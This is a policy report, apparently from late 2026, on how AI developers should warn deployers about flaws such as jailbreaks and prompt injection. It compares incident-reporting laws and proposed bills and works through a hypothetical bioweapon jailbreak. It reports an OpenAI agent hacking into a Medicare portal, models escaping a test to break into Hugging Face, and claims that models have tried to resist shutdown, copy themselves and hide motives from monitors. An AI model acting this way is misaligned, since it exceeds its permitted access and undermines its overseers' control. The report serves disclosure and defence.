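President Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), relies on cooperation rather than new duties for developers.

One is the clearinghouse that Anthropic promised to join. The order gave the Treasury and the government's security agencies 30 days to set it up with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. It is meant to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, check that they are real, decide which to fix first and help distribute the patches. This is a sensible response to AI models that find flaws in ordinary software faster than people can repair them. But the order doesn't mention jailbreaks or other flaws in the AI models themselves. Because the clearinghouse brings developers and operators together, it could take on that work if the government extended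 its remit.

The other part is a voluntary review of new models. The head of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models have strong enough cyber abilities to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order doesn't authorise compulsory licensing or approval of models before release. The export control order on Anthropic came ten days after Trump signed this one, under separate powers. A developer can therefore take part in a voluntary review and still face a compulsory order with no notice.

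Officials finished the review framework by the start of August but hadn't published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results or say who took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had submitted its Astra model, and he called the process "productive". Semafor reported the White House didn't plan to publish the details. It also cited a Politico report that the reviews would cover only the most advanced American models and leave out cheaper ones.

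Semafor's columnist thinks the secrecy matters less than it seems, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe and the real purpose is to give the government a head start. There is good reason to keep the test secret, since publishing a test of cyberattack skills could help attackers and let developers train for it. That reason doesn't extend to the procedure. Deployers could safely be told what happens when a reviewer finds a serious jailbreak, who has to fix it, and whether the model can go on sale in the meantime. Currently, a hospital choosing between two models can't find out whether the government has reviewed either of them.

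Few other governments have relatively stable systems for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries from public information up to the end of August and found such systems in fewer than 30% of them, or at most seven. It could have missed confidential arrangements, but deployers couldn't count on those anyway.

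### The duties compared

| Rule and when it applies | Who must act | Trigger | Deadline | Who receives the notice | Are deployers told? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, ban on sexual material (since 2 December 2026) | Provider | Observed or reported misuse | None in days | No notice required | No |
| AI Act, Article 20 (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Provider of a high-risk system | Reason to think the system breaks the Act | Correct immediately, no limit for notices | Distributors and deployers, plus authorities if there is a risk | Yes |
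| AI Act, Article 26 (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Deployer of a high-risk system | Reason to think the system is dangerous | Without undue delay | Provider or distributor, and authorities | No, the deployer sends the notice |
| AI Act, Article 73 (since August 2026, but little effect before December 2027) | Provider of a high-risk system | Serious incident | 2, 10 or 15 days | National authority or AI Office | No |
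| AI Act, Article 53 (since August 2025) | Developer of a general-purpose model | Documentation is out of date | None, but signatories of the Code normally answer questions in 14 days | Businesses that build on the model | Partly |
| AI Act, Article 55 (since August 2025) | Developer of a model with systemic risk | Serious incident | Without undue delay; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the Code | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | No |
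| California's SB 53 (since January 2026) | Developer of a frontier model | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or another authority in the 24-hour case | No |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Large developer of a frontier model | Safety incident | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | No |
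| Executive order of June 2026 | Nobody outside government | None | None for companies | No notice required | No |

### One jailbreak, before anyone is harmed

On Monday 14 December 2026, a large developer confirms that a jailbreak gets its newest model to give detailed help with a biological weapon. The developer has found no sign in its records that anyone has used the jailbreak for harm. It has signed the Code of Practice and sells the model in Europe and the United States. The insurer, the travel agency, the bank and the clinic all have assistants built on the model.

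European law probably requires the developer to do something about the jailbreak. Article 55 obliges it to reduce systemic risks, and a model that helps with biological weapons is a standard example of such a risk. Under the Code, the developer should also update its report to the AI Office if the jailbreak undermines its case that the model is acceptably safe. Neither duty comes with a deadline of a few days. The developer doesn't have to file an incident report, because there hasn't been a serious incident.

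No other rule in the table clearly applies that Monday. The ban on sexual material doesn't cover weapons. Articles 20 and 26 aren't in force, and they wouldn't cover four email assistants if they were. California's law applies only if there is harm or a deceptive model, and New York's doesn't take effect for another 18 days. The Cyber Resilience Act requires a report only once somebody is actively exploiting a flaw. The developer can therefore comply with all of these laws without telling any of the four businesses.

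Small changes to the case give very different results. If someone uses the jailbreak and one person dies, the developer has ten days to tell the AI Office under the Code. It probably has nothing to report to California, because one death is far below the state's threshold for a catastrophe and the developer never lost control of the model. If the jailbreak instead produces intimate images of real people, the developer must correct the flaw in the EU, but nobody has to be warned. If, in 2028, a software company has built a new hospital sorting system on the model, Article 20 may require that company to inform the hospitals, provided the flaw affects the system and someone has told the company about it.

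In December 2026, Article 53 gives the four businesses their best chance of learning about the jailbreak from the developer. Each has built a system on the model, so each can ask whether the developer knows of any serious flaws that affect it. Under the Code, the developer should normally answer within 14 days, although it may withhold details it considers confidential. But a business that hasn't heard of the jailbreak has no particular reason to ask that week.

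## How should a warning reach deployers, and how fast?

A developer's warning to its customers has to reach somebody who can act on it. Developers and hosts already send messages through many channels, including website bulletins and emails to whoever opened the account. Most of these channels exist for other purposes, such as announcing outages and new features, and few let the sender check whether anyone has read a warning.

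### How companies announce AI flaws today

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security told Microsoft about a flaw in its AI assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot. The flaw, which they called EchoLeak, let an attacker make Copilot send out sensitive information without the victim doing anything. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*. Microsoft published a security bulletin in June, rating the flaw critical but telling customers they didn't need to do anything, SecurityWeek reported.

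Customers learned of EchoLeak about five months after Microsoft did, when it was no longer harmful. An earlier bulletin would have let them restrict what Copilot could read, but it would also have helped attackers find the flaw, and Microsoft knew of no attack that had used it. Delaying a warning is defensible when only the supplier can fix the flaw, although four months is a long time to hope that nobody else finds it before it is fixed.

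Microsoft published a similar bulletin in 2026 for another Copilot flaw that could disclose information. It said it had already fully mitigated the flaw and was publishing the bulletin for transparency. Companies that receive hundreds of bulletins can use tags to sort out this kind automatically. For example, EchoLeak's entry in a public vulnerability database, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*, is tagged "exclusively-hosted-service", which means that only the supplier runs the affected service. "No action" means only that customers have nothing to repair. A law firm whose assistant could read its clients' files may still want to check whether anyone stole them, so even this kind of bulletin should give the dates when the service was vulnerable.

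On 31 March 2026, attackers slipped malicious code into Axios, a free software library, and one of OpenAI's automated tools downloaded it. The tool had access to the certificate that Macs use to check that an app comes from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) says that the attackers probably hadn't obtained the certificate but that the company would replace it anyway. In April, OpenAI told Mac users of ChatGPT, its coding agent Codex and its browser Atlas to update by 8 May.

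OpenAI published the notice in a blog post on a Friday night, ten days after the malicious download, according to Axios' *OpenAI flags software supply chain scare* (2026). It also posted the notice on X, as Mint's *Mac users, update your ChatGPT app immediately* (2026) reported, and offered the update inside the apps. A business that relied on the blog would have had to keep checking it. OpenAI's *Security* page lists posts about incidents among announcements of new models and programmes.

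The notice was better on authentication. A criminal with the stolen certificate could have sent out a fake app with a fake warning, so OpenAI told people not to install anything from a link in an email or message. For businesses that let their Macs run only approved apps, OpenAI put the new certificate's fingerprint on a help page. Within weeks, OpenAI had to replace the certificate again after attackers compromised another piece of software. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* gave 12 June as the date when the old certificate would stop working.

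The remaining channels suit some deployers much better than others. An account email goes to the address on file, which may belong to the finance department or to someone who has left. Status pages are for outages, and a jailbroken model usually keeps running, so the flaw may never appear there. Release notes describe what is new in a version, so the travel agency that pinned an old version has little reason to read them. A cloud host can put a notice in the bank's account, but only if the developer has told the host about the flaw. The clinic downloaded its model from a repository a year ago and would see a warning on the model's page only if it went back there.

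| Channel | Does it reach every affected deployer? | Will they read it in time? | Can they check that it is real? | Does it confirm receipt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account email | Direct customers only | Depends on who owns the address | With difficulty, unless it asks them to log in and read the notice there | No |
| Status page | Anyone who looks or subscribes | Yes in an outage, otherwise unlikely | Yes, on the company's own site | No |
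| Release notes | Anyone who looks | Often only at the next upgrade | Yes, on the company's own site | No |
| Security bulletin | Anyone who looks, and software can look for them | Within hours if software checks, otherwise perhaps never | Yes, on the company's own site | No |
| Notice in a cloud account | The host's customers | If somebody watches the account | Yes, after logging in | Only if the host asks for it |
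| Model repository page | Anyone who returns to the page | Rarely | Yes, if the developer controls the page | No |
| Update inside an app | Everyone who opens the app | At the next use | Yes, through the certificate | Possibly, if the app reports its version |

No channel in the table is good enough alone. For customers of a developer or cloud host, the best pair is probably a notice they see after logging in and a bulletin their software can read. A developer or host that runs the model can also see from its own records which customers still use the flawed version, which is more useful than knowing who opened an email. People running downloaded copies have to rely almost entirely on the bulletin.

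### The Medicare email

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending hacked into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The flaw was in the portal, so Services Australia, which runs it, was a victim and not a deployer. But the government later released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case that show in unusual detail what happens to a warning from an AI developer.

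OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. It told the agency 29 days later. The rest of the timeline, in Australian time, is almost as discouraging:

- **10 September, 2:42 am:** OpenAI emailed an address where members of the public can report security problems.
- **11 September, 2:12 pm:** The agency's security staff found the email during a daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
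- **14 September:** After the weekend, they began checking whether the flaw was real.
- **15 September:** They confirmed it and took the portal offline at 6 pm.

The portal stayed online for more than five and a half days after the email. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute didn't hear about the breach until 19 September.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese objected to the delay and the use of a public inbox. OpenAI said it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, gave a similar explanation to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October but conceded that it is "better to inform even with partial information", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also said OpenAI would now notify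 affected parties immediately and send regular updates, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

A company can send a two-sentence warning before it has finished investigating. If OpenAI had told Services Australia on 12 August that its agent had got into the portal and that it was still working out what the agent had seen, the agency could have closed the hole a month earlier. Until the agency closed it, anyone else who found the hole could have used it. OpenAI had some excuse, since it found the breach while reviewing billions of agent runs and has since notified more than 100 organisations of similar incidents. Kwon also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email.

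The email could also have been more useful. TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful* quotes OpenAI's recommendation that the responsible team investigate the vulnerability and consider how to prevent it. OpenAI also offered a briefing and evidence, but the published passages don't include an interim step such as taking the portal offline. They read like an ordinary tip from a researcher, and the agency handled the email like one.

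### What a contact list and an inventory would add

A list of security contacts would fix much of this with little effort. Each deployer would give its developer or host a phone number and a shared email address that several people watch, including on weekends. The developer would test these contacts once or twice a year. In an emergency, it would ask for a reply and phone any deployer that didn't send one. Both sides could also agree beforehand how the deployer can check that a warning is real, for example by logging in to its account and looking for the same message.

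Services Australia wouldn't have been on OpenAI's contact list, since a developer can't keep contacts for every organisation its agents might break into. The obvious alternative is to warn the national cybersecurity agency. In Australia, that is the Australian Signals Directorate, which heard about the Medicare breach only on 15 September and contacted OpenAI the next day.

A contact list that also records which businesses run which flawed models would be valuable to attackers. Gekker and colleagues advise treating any system for sharing security information as a high-value asset, because a break-in could increase the risk the system was meant to reduce. The developer can limit the danger by storing contacts separately from technical records and collecting only the information it needs.

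For its part, a deployer should keep an inventory of the AI models it uses, recording each one's version, where it runs, what data and tools it can reach, and who may switch it off. Without one, an organisation can lose a lot of time searching for affected systems, as a case from ordinary software shows. In October 2026, two critical flaws emerged in PHP, a programming language behind roughly 70% of websites. Don Smith of the security company Sophos said that the immediate challenge was finding every place where PHP was running, sometimes inside products whose owners had no idea it was there (ITWeb's *PHP2Shell alarm a major cyber security wake-up call*). Owners of WordPress sites, which run on PHP, also had to find out who was responsible for repairing it, because WordPress's automatic updates wouldn't do it.

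AI models can be just as hard to find. The insurer knows about the assistant it built, but may not know that its recruitment software or phone system uses the same model. An inventory should therefore include models inside products the deployer buys, which means asking suppliers before an emergency.

### Four messages instead of one

A developer choosing between a quick warning and a complete one can send both, one after the other. The PHP team ended up doing this, though it had planned to publish everything at once, at 2 pm GMT on 21 October. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a two-month effort, led by the company, in which the PHP maintainers wrote the fixes while firms such as Cloudflare prepared protections.

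On 20 October, somebody revealed the PHP flaws' identification numbers on a public forum. Within hours, a researcher posted what he claimed were the full details and two working attacks, although iTnews had no independent confirmation that the attacks worked (*Critical flaws strike PHP as disclosure embargo is broken*, 2026). The European and Australian authorities then warned operators, before a patch was available, to find their PHP systems and prepare to update. CERT-EU added that anyone who couldn't patch at once should consider isolating the affected sites from the internet.

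The PHP team confirmed the flaws, their severity and the hour of the release, and said it might release the patches earlier if details leaked or attacks began. It held back the technical details and the list of affected versions until the patches were out, according to The Straits Times' *Patch or go dark*. The early confirmation also corrected some of the rumours. The person on the forum had given the wrong date and a severity of 10 out of 10, but the PHP team rated it 9.2, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*.

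The early warnings were broad because the PHP team hadn't said which versions were vulnerable. The authorities could say only that every version since PHP 5 might be, so some operators may have spent a night preparing for a flaw their servers didn't have. That wasted effort is minor compared with a hijacked server, and the advisory released with the patches could correct the warnings.

An AI developer could plan such a sequence from the start. Take the flaw from earlier in this report, in which a hostile email makes an assistant send private records to an outsider:

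| Message | When | What to include | What to leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| First alert | Within hours, once the developer has reproduced the flaw | The possible harm, the models that may have the flaw, an interim step (take away the assistant's permission to send email) and the time of the next message | How the hostile email works, and any example of one |
| Fuller advisory | Within a few days | Exact versions and fingerprints, versions without the flaw, its severity, and the filter with instructions | Phrases or patterns from which someone could rebuild the technique |
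| Confirmed fix | Once somebody outside the developer's team has repeated the test | The repaired version, how many attacks succeeded before and after, and what legitimate work the fix may interrupt | The emails used in the test |
| All-clear | When deployers can safely undo the interim step | Which versions may have their permissions back, which may not, and what risk remains | The technique, for as long as people run unrepaired copies |

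An attacker who reads the first alert learns that hostile emails can work on this model. For an injection, this helps only a little, because attackers already know to try email. With a new kind of jailbreak, even a hint about the method could save an attacker days of searching.

Deployers will also want to know whether somebody has already attacked them. The developer can't simply publish phrases to search for, because they could reveal the technique. It can search its own records for the insurer and the travel agency, and the host can do the same for the bank if its contract allows. The clinic can search for effects, such as messages its assistant sent to unfamiliar addresses, without knowing the technique.

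The all-clear is easy to forget, but a deployer that never receives one may leave its assistant unable to send email for months, or restore that permission too early because staff are complaining. The all-clear can't come on the same date for everyone. The insurer might get its all-clear when the developer has tested the repaired model, while the bank has to wait until it has retrained and tested its own version.

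### How much exposure does speed prevent?

Counting "instance-days" helps to compare a faster fix with a longer period of secrecy. An instance-day is one day that one unprotected instance runs while attackers know how to exploit it. If 1,000 instances have the flaw and deployers fix half of the remaining ones every two days, 500 are left after two days, 250 after four days, and 1,000 × 2^(−t/2) after *t* days. The total exposure is 1,000 × 2/ln 2, or about 2,885 instance-days.

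| Case | Calculation | Exposure in instance-days |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers are ready at once | 1,000 × 2/ln 2 | about 2,885 |
| Attackers need five days | 2,885 × 2^(−5/2) | about 510 |
| Attackers are ready at once, but a central fix protects 900 instances after six hours | 900 × 0.25 + 100 × 2/ln 2 | about 514 |

Five days of secrecy and a six-hour central fix each remove about 82% of the exposure here. But the developer or host controls how quickly it installs a filter on its own servers, whereas nobody can promise that attackers will need five days. One analyst built a working attack from a published React fix in half an hour. After the PHP leak, Cloudflare's chief executive counted thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the official announcement and tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, according to Hindustan Times' *Ondřej Surý*. For a valuable target, it is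 therefore realistic to assume that attackers are ready at once.

Exposure falls from 514 to about 289 if the host has the filter in place before the first public alert, as Cloudflare did for React2Shell, and attackers learn of the flaw only from that alert. All the remaining exposure comes from the 100 instances that the filter doesn't cover. Even with the six-hour delay, those 100 account for more than half of the exposure, although they are only a tenth of the instances. Once the central fix is in place, the developer should spend its time finding businesses like the clinic.

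Delays in noticing a warning also prolong exposure. If all 1,000 deployers took 36 hours to notice it, as Services Australia did, and attackers were ready from the start, the delay would add 1,500 instance-days of exposure in the case without a central fix.

The figures optimistically assume that deployers start work as soon as the warning goes out and keep up the same pace to the end, that every fix works completely, and that everyone eventually installs one. In practice, some deployers never will. If 50 of the 1,000 instances stayed unprotected, they would add 3,000 instance-days in two months, more than the other 950 combined. The calculation also treats all instances alike, although an attack on the clinic's patient records could do far more harm than one on the travel agency's bookings. It counts opportunities for attack rather than actual attacks, and leaves out the damage a hurried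 fix can do.

### When haste does the damage

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its protective software on Windows computers around the world, and about 8.5 million of them crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this didn't fix the computers that had already crashed, and technicians had to repair many by hand. No attacker was involved. The update was meant to help the software recognise new threats, and CrowdStrike had sent it to all its customers at once.

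A central fix for an AI flaw could fail in a similar way. A filter that reaches 900 instances in six hours could block their normal work as well as protect them. The developer could reduce this risk by switching the filter on for 1% of requests, then for 10%, and checking each time how many ordinary requests it blocks. With 900 instances waiting, each extra hour of testing adds 37.5 instance-days of exposure, a delay worth accepting to help avoid an outage for all of them. A bad filter is also easier to undo than CrowdStrike's update, because the developer can switch it off on its own servers.

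OpenAI took care to avoid this kind of damage with its Mac certificate. Cancelling the old certificate at once could have stopped people from installing its apps or opening them for the first time. So OpenAI first made sure that Macs would block any fake app newly signed with the certificate by default, and only then gave users about four weeks to update. It promised to shorten the period if it saw anyone misusing the certificate. Quickly blocking new fakes centrally had already removed most of the danger, so it was reasonable to give users longer to act.

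CrowdStrike's failure is a good reason to test a fix before releasing it to everyone, but a much weaker reason to delay a warning, because a warning can't crash a computer. A wrong warning can still do harm, since a hospital may switch off a system it needs, so the interim step should be the mildest one that removes the danger. Taking away one permission is usually better than telling everyone to stop using the system.

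### Speed or completeness?

Gekker and colleagues want information sharing to put speed and usefulness ahead of completeness, with early warnings and advice that organisations can follow during an attack. They argue that AI changes so fast that a flaw discovered today may be irrelevant within months, so shared information has less time to be useful. They disclose that some of them work for companies that sell AI security services and could gain from their recommendations, but their argument for speed doesn't depend on who makes it. OpenAI reached the same conclusion after the Medicare breach, and its reputation suffered somewhat.

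The Frontier Model Forum asks for deadlines that leave time for thorough analysis. It argues that if a deadline assumes a company has already found the root cause, the company will either file an unreliable report or face an unrealistic burden. It also warns about information that lacks context or clear relevance to the person who has to act on it. Deployers that get vague alerts every week will soon stop opening them.

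The two positions are closer than they look because they concern different kinds of notice. The Forum discusses formal reports to authorities, and elsewhere in the same brief it calls for timely notice to the people who can use it. Gekker and colleagues describe warnings that somebody has to act on that day. A first alert about the hostile email doesn't need to identify the root cause, because removing the assistant's permission to send email works whatever the cause is. The analysis can go into a fuller advisory a few days later. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act already divides manufacturers' reports to the authorities in this way.

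A developer that sends warnings in stages must still decide when to send the first one. OpenAI could have justified waiting in August by saying it was still validating the facts, and a developer with a jailbreak report can always run one more test. It is probably best to warn deployers as soon as they could do something useful with what the developer knows, even if the developer can't yet explain the flaw. By that standard, OpenAI should have written to Services Australia in August, because the agency could have taken its portal offline. Microsoft has a better case for keeping quiet about EchoLeak until it had fixed the flaw, since it could protect every customer itself. But customers could have limited what Copilot could read, so Microsoft's silence would not have been justified if attackers had started using the flaw before May.

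A prompt private warning also doesn't require prompt publication. While the Medicare portal was offline and the agency was still checking its records, its head of cybersecurity wanted OpenAI to publish nothing without the agency's agreement. OpenAI had just said it would publish incidents of this general kind within six business days if they were ready for disclosure, or within 12 if they needed a little more investigation. An affected organisation may reasonably want a warning within hours and publication a week or two later. When thousands of deployers share a flaw, the developer can't count on the warning staying private that long, so the first alert has to be safe for attackers to read.

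## How do recent proposals divide the duties?

Contact lists, staged alerts and all-clears remain largely voluntary for AI developers. Several American proposals from 2025 and 2026 would make parts of the response compulsory, and they differ mainly in who takes charge. They mostly target mass-casualty attacks and models that escape control, so it isn't clear how they would apply to an ordinary shared flaw. The jailbreak in the earlier example, which a developer confirmed on 14 December, is a useful test because it elicited help with a biological weapon but hadn't yet hurt anyone.

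### A government agency in charge

Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes compulsory rules for the most capable AI models. The rules begin before release, when the developer must write a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model won't threaten national security once the public can use it. A broad claim, such as "this model poses no unacceptable cyber threat", rests on narrower ones, for example that the model can't help a technical person without security training find and exploit vulnerabilities. The developer could support that narrower claim with a trial comparing how well novices do with and without the model.

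An incident is then any event that weakens a claim in the case, even if nobody was hurt. Nuclear plants already report incidents in a similar way. In 2024 the operator of an American plant reported that a backup containment structure had been out of action for eight hours, although nothing suggested that the reactor was about to melt down. Ortega prefers this approach to a definition from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, under which an event counts if it "could plausibly lead to" serious harm. The staff on duty may not know enough about water plants, for example, to judge that quickly.

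The developer must notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, by calling an emergency phone line or writing to a monitored 24-hour inbox. The developer describes what happened, the effects and what it has done so far. The agency coordinates any emergency containment. Afterwards, the agency may demand records and access to the model to find the cause, and it can order all relevant developers to improve their safeguards, including those that had no incident.

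Ortega follows an invented case through these steps:

1. A developer discovers that someone has used its model to prepare deceptive emails to employees of an electricity grid, presumably to bring the grid down. Its national security case had claimed that the model's safeguards would withstand jailbreaks, so this is an incident.
2. Six hours later, the developer phones the agency. It has blocked the attacker's access and passes on what it knows about the attacker's identity and plans.
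3. The agency warns the grid, checks that the attack hasn't happened yet and gives the attacker's details to the police.
4. Twenty days after the first report, the agency begins to investigate the cause. It finds a new jailbreak that got past Llama Guard, a safety classifier.
5. The agency builds tests from similar jailbreaks and orders developers to run them before they release new models.

The grid's operator is warned quickly as the target of the attack, but the scenario includes no deployers of the model. Other businesses using Llama Guard to protect their systems would probably have the same weakness, yet the agency doesn't start looking for it until day 20. Its new tests then apply to unreleased models, so they don't help systems already in use. Ortega mentions in a footnote that companies building on a model might need a way to report incidents, and leaves open-weight models to future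 research.

The most serious objection is that the developer writes the claims that determine what it must later report, so it has a reason to make as few as possible. Ortega acknowledges this and suggests that the agency review each case before release and insist on broad claims. That would probably work, but broad claims would lead to too many reports, because almost any jailbreak weakens the claim that a model's safeguards are robust, and FAR.AI found hundreds on some models. The agency would need to set a minimum severity for reports, perhaps using one of the new jailbreak scales. Ortega doesn't say how strong the evidence against a claim must be, and proposes no penalties.

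Even so, the definition is a real improvement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of another proposal, notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, there was still no settled definition of a reportable "critical" incident. Under Ortega's rules, the developer would have done much of the work of defining a reportable incident before release. It would have to report the 14 December jailbreak by the next day if it had claimed in its case that the model's safeguards would hold.

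### A power to switch the model off

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, focuses on one mitigation. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into systems at the AI company Hugging Face.

The bill covers a company that runs an AI system, or a product that includes one, if the system took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. The company must also offer that technology to others online and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. It doesn't need to have trained the model, so a large cloud host could qualify, and perhaps a software company with a very successful product built on someone else's model.

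These companies would need to be able to cut off particular accounts, stop the system from answering or shut it down completely. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of CISA, would write the detailed rules. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder options, such as slowing the system, removing one of its abilities or moving the work that depends on it to a backup. The bill calls these "deployment corrections", the term O'Brien and colleagues used in 2023.

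A company would have 15 days to report a "covered incident", and the Secretary could order it to act once one had occurred. There are four kinds, all of which must happen outside structured testing:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
- the system hiding an ability, intention or action from those monitoring it;
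- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

The list doesn't mention jailbreaks. The 14 December jailbreak would probably count only after it had contributed to ten deaths, and even then a lawyer could dispute whether the harm resulted from the system's conduct or the attacker's.

The bill sets much stronger duties once an order has been issued. The company must preserve the model's weights and records, notify "each operator or user" as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The Secretary must then verify this through an audit, an inspection or technical data. Fines for breaking these emergency rules can reach $20 million a day, compared with $2 million for other violations. The insurer would therefore learn that its model was going offline and how the shutdown might affect the insurer. But the notice only has to describe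 the order, so the insurer might not learn what the flaw was or whether someone had already used it to steal records. The order would change very little for the clinic's downloaded copy.

The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request is denied. The company can also go to court within 60 days.

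One objection to a kill switch is that a capable model may resist it. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* warns that such models could copy themselves across the internet, hide their motives or disable the switch, and reports that models have already tried all three. This is a serious problem when a model has escaped control, but it matters less for a jailbreak, where the adversary is a person and the developer still controls its own servers.

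For shared flaws, the greater weakness is that the government can't order anything until an incident has happened. The milder measures are meant for cases where there is "evidence of a credible risk", so they would give companies a useful way to act earlier, but companies could still choose not to act before an incident.

Rep. Ted Lieu called on 6 August for Congress to pass the bill by the end of the year, according to his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). PolicyRisk's bill-tracking page, *AI Kill Switch Act*, still listed the bill as in committee at the end of August.

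### The developer in charge, with outside checks

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the House on the same day. It leaves the developer to handle most problems but adds audits, reports and an emergency power. Its duties increase with the size of the developer:

| Developer | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Any that has trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations | Publish a report on each new model, with a way for people to contact the company, and report critical safety incidents |
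| Large: over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development costs over three years | Also publish a safety framework, hire an auditor every year and register three contacts with the government |
| Very large: over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development costs over three years | Also hire a licensed independent verifier |

A developer would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The period would start when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. If lives are in imminent danger, the developer would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours of discovering the incident. Fines could reach $1 million a day for each violation.

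Members of the public could also report incidents to the Under Secretary in confidence. This would give someone who finds a flaw another place to report it if the developer ignores them. But the Under Secretary must review developers' reports and only "may" review those from the public.

The incidents are the same four kinds as in California's law, except that stolen weights and loss of control count even if nobody dies or is injured. This means three of the four don't require any harm, as *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary on the bill, points out. A jailbreak still counts only once it has led to a catastrophe, so the developer wouldn't have to report the 14 December jailbreak as an incident.

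The independent verifier could still catch the jailbreak. Suppose the verifier of a very large developer learns of it and concludes that day that its earlier finding of acceptable risk no longer holds. The verifier has until 21 December to send a report to the developer and the Under Secretary. If it reports on that date, the developer has until 28 December to describe what it will do, and the verifier has until 4 January to judge whether that is enough. The Under Secretary can also require a separate assessment of whether the developer has made the recommended corrections. This is one of the few arrangements in these proposals for checking a fix before anyone is hurt. The process is slow for a jailbreak that someone could post online at any time, although a verifier that sees an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

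The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, but only if the risk is present or impending. The bill sets the same high threshold for a catastrophe as California's law. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary renews the final order based on new evidence. The developer can demand a hearing at which the Secretary must justify the order. Fines for violations can reach $10 million a day.

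Anthropic would have been much better off with such an order in June. Officials would have had to describe the danger "with reasonable particularity", state the conditions for lifting the restrictions and explain any possible fix. They could also have restricted only certain users, uses or ways of accessing the model. According to the summary, federal officials could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only through this route. They might still be able to use export controls if they gave a different reason, such as keeping technology from foreigners.

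*Congress moves at tech pace* objects that the government would see a lot but could act only on large events. The Fable 5 case is a good answer to part of this objection, because a power to take a product away from all its customers should have a high threshold. But many flaws that are too small for an emergency order still need fixing. For those, the bill requires very large developers to respond to the verifier's recommendations, but leaves the rules on when they must carry them out to later regulations. Smaller developers wouldn't have a verifier.

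The House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by 9 September.

### Would punishment make companies hide flaws?

Timothy Laseter, a professor at the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business, worries that rules like these could lead companies to hide vulnerabilities for fear that reporting them would automatically lead to punishment or an unjustified shutdown. He told Buie-Moltz in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* that this would be the worst outcome. He wants policy to maximise fast disclosure and joint repair.

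His colleague Chris Parker compares AI flaws to defects in consumer products. A manufacturer sometimes discovers a defect that neither customers nor regulators can see, so a good recall system gives it a reason to come forward and credibly threatens a penalty if it doesn't. The analogy is imperfect, according to the article, because a carmaker can usually identify and replace a faulty part, while an AI system may behave differently depending on its instructions and surroundings. A company also can't disclose a problem it never detected, so a duty to report achieves little without monitoring.

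The incentive Laseter describes is plausible, though he offers a judgement rather than data. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a House bill by Moran whose text dates from June, addresses it most directly. Developers would have seven days to report certain events and dangerous capabilities to the Secretary of Commerce, and less time if serious harm was imminent. Nobody could use the report as evidence against the developer in court, and no government could use it to regulate or penalise the developer. Failing to report could cost a developer up to $2 million a day.

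Such broad protection gives the developer a strong reason to report, but it might also shelter a developer that reports a flaw and then does nothing about it. The bill limits that risk with two exceptions. The government may still use the information to prevent harm, and anyone may still hold the developer liable with evidence from another source. A victim who can show independently that the developer left a known flaw unfixed could still sue, which seems a fair balance.

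The bill also covers more jailbreaks than the other two. Developers must report abilities that could materially help people build biological weapons they couldn't otherwise build, if the danger to the public or national security is serious enough. They must also report near misses in which luck rather than their safeguards prevented harm. The 14 December jailbreak would probably qualify, and the report would be due by 21 December.

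### What would deployers have to do?

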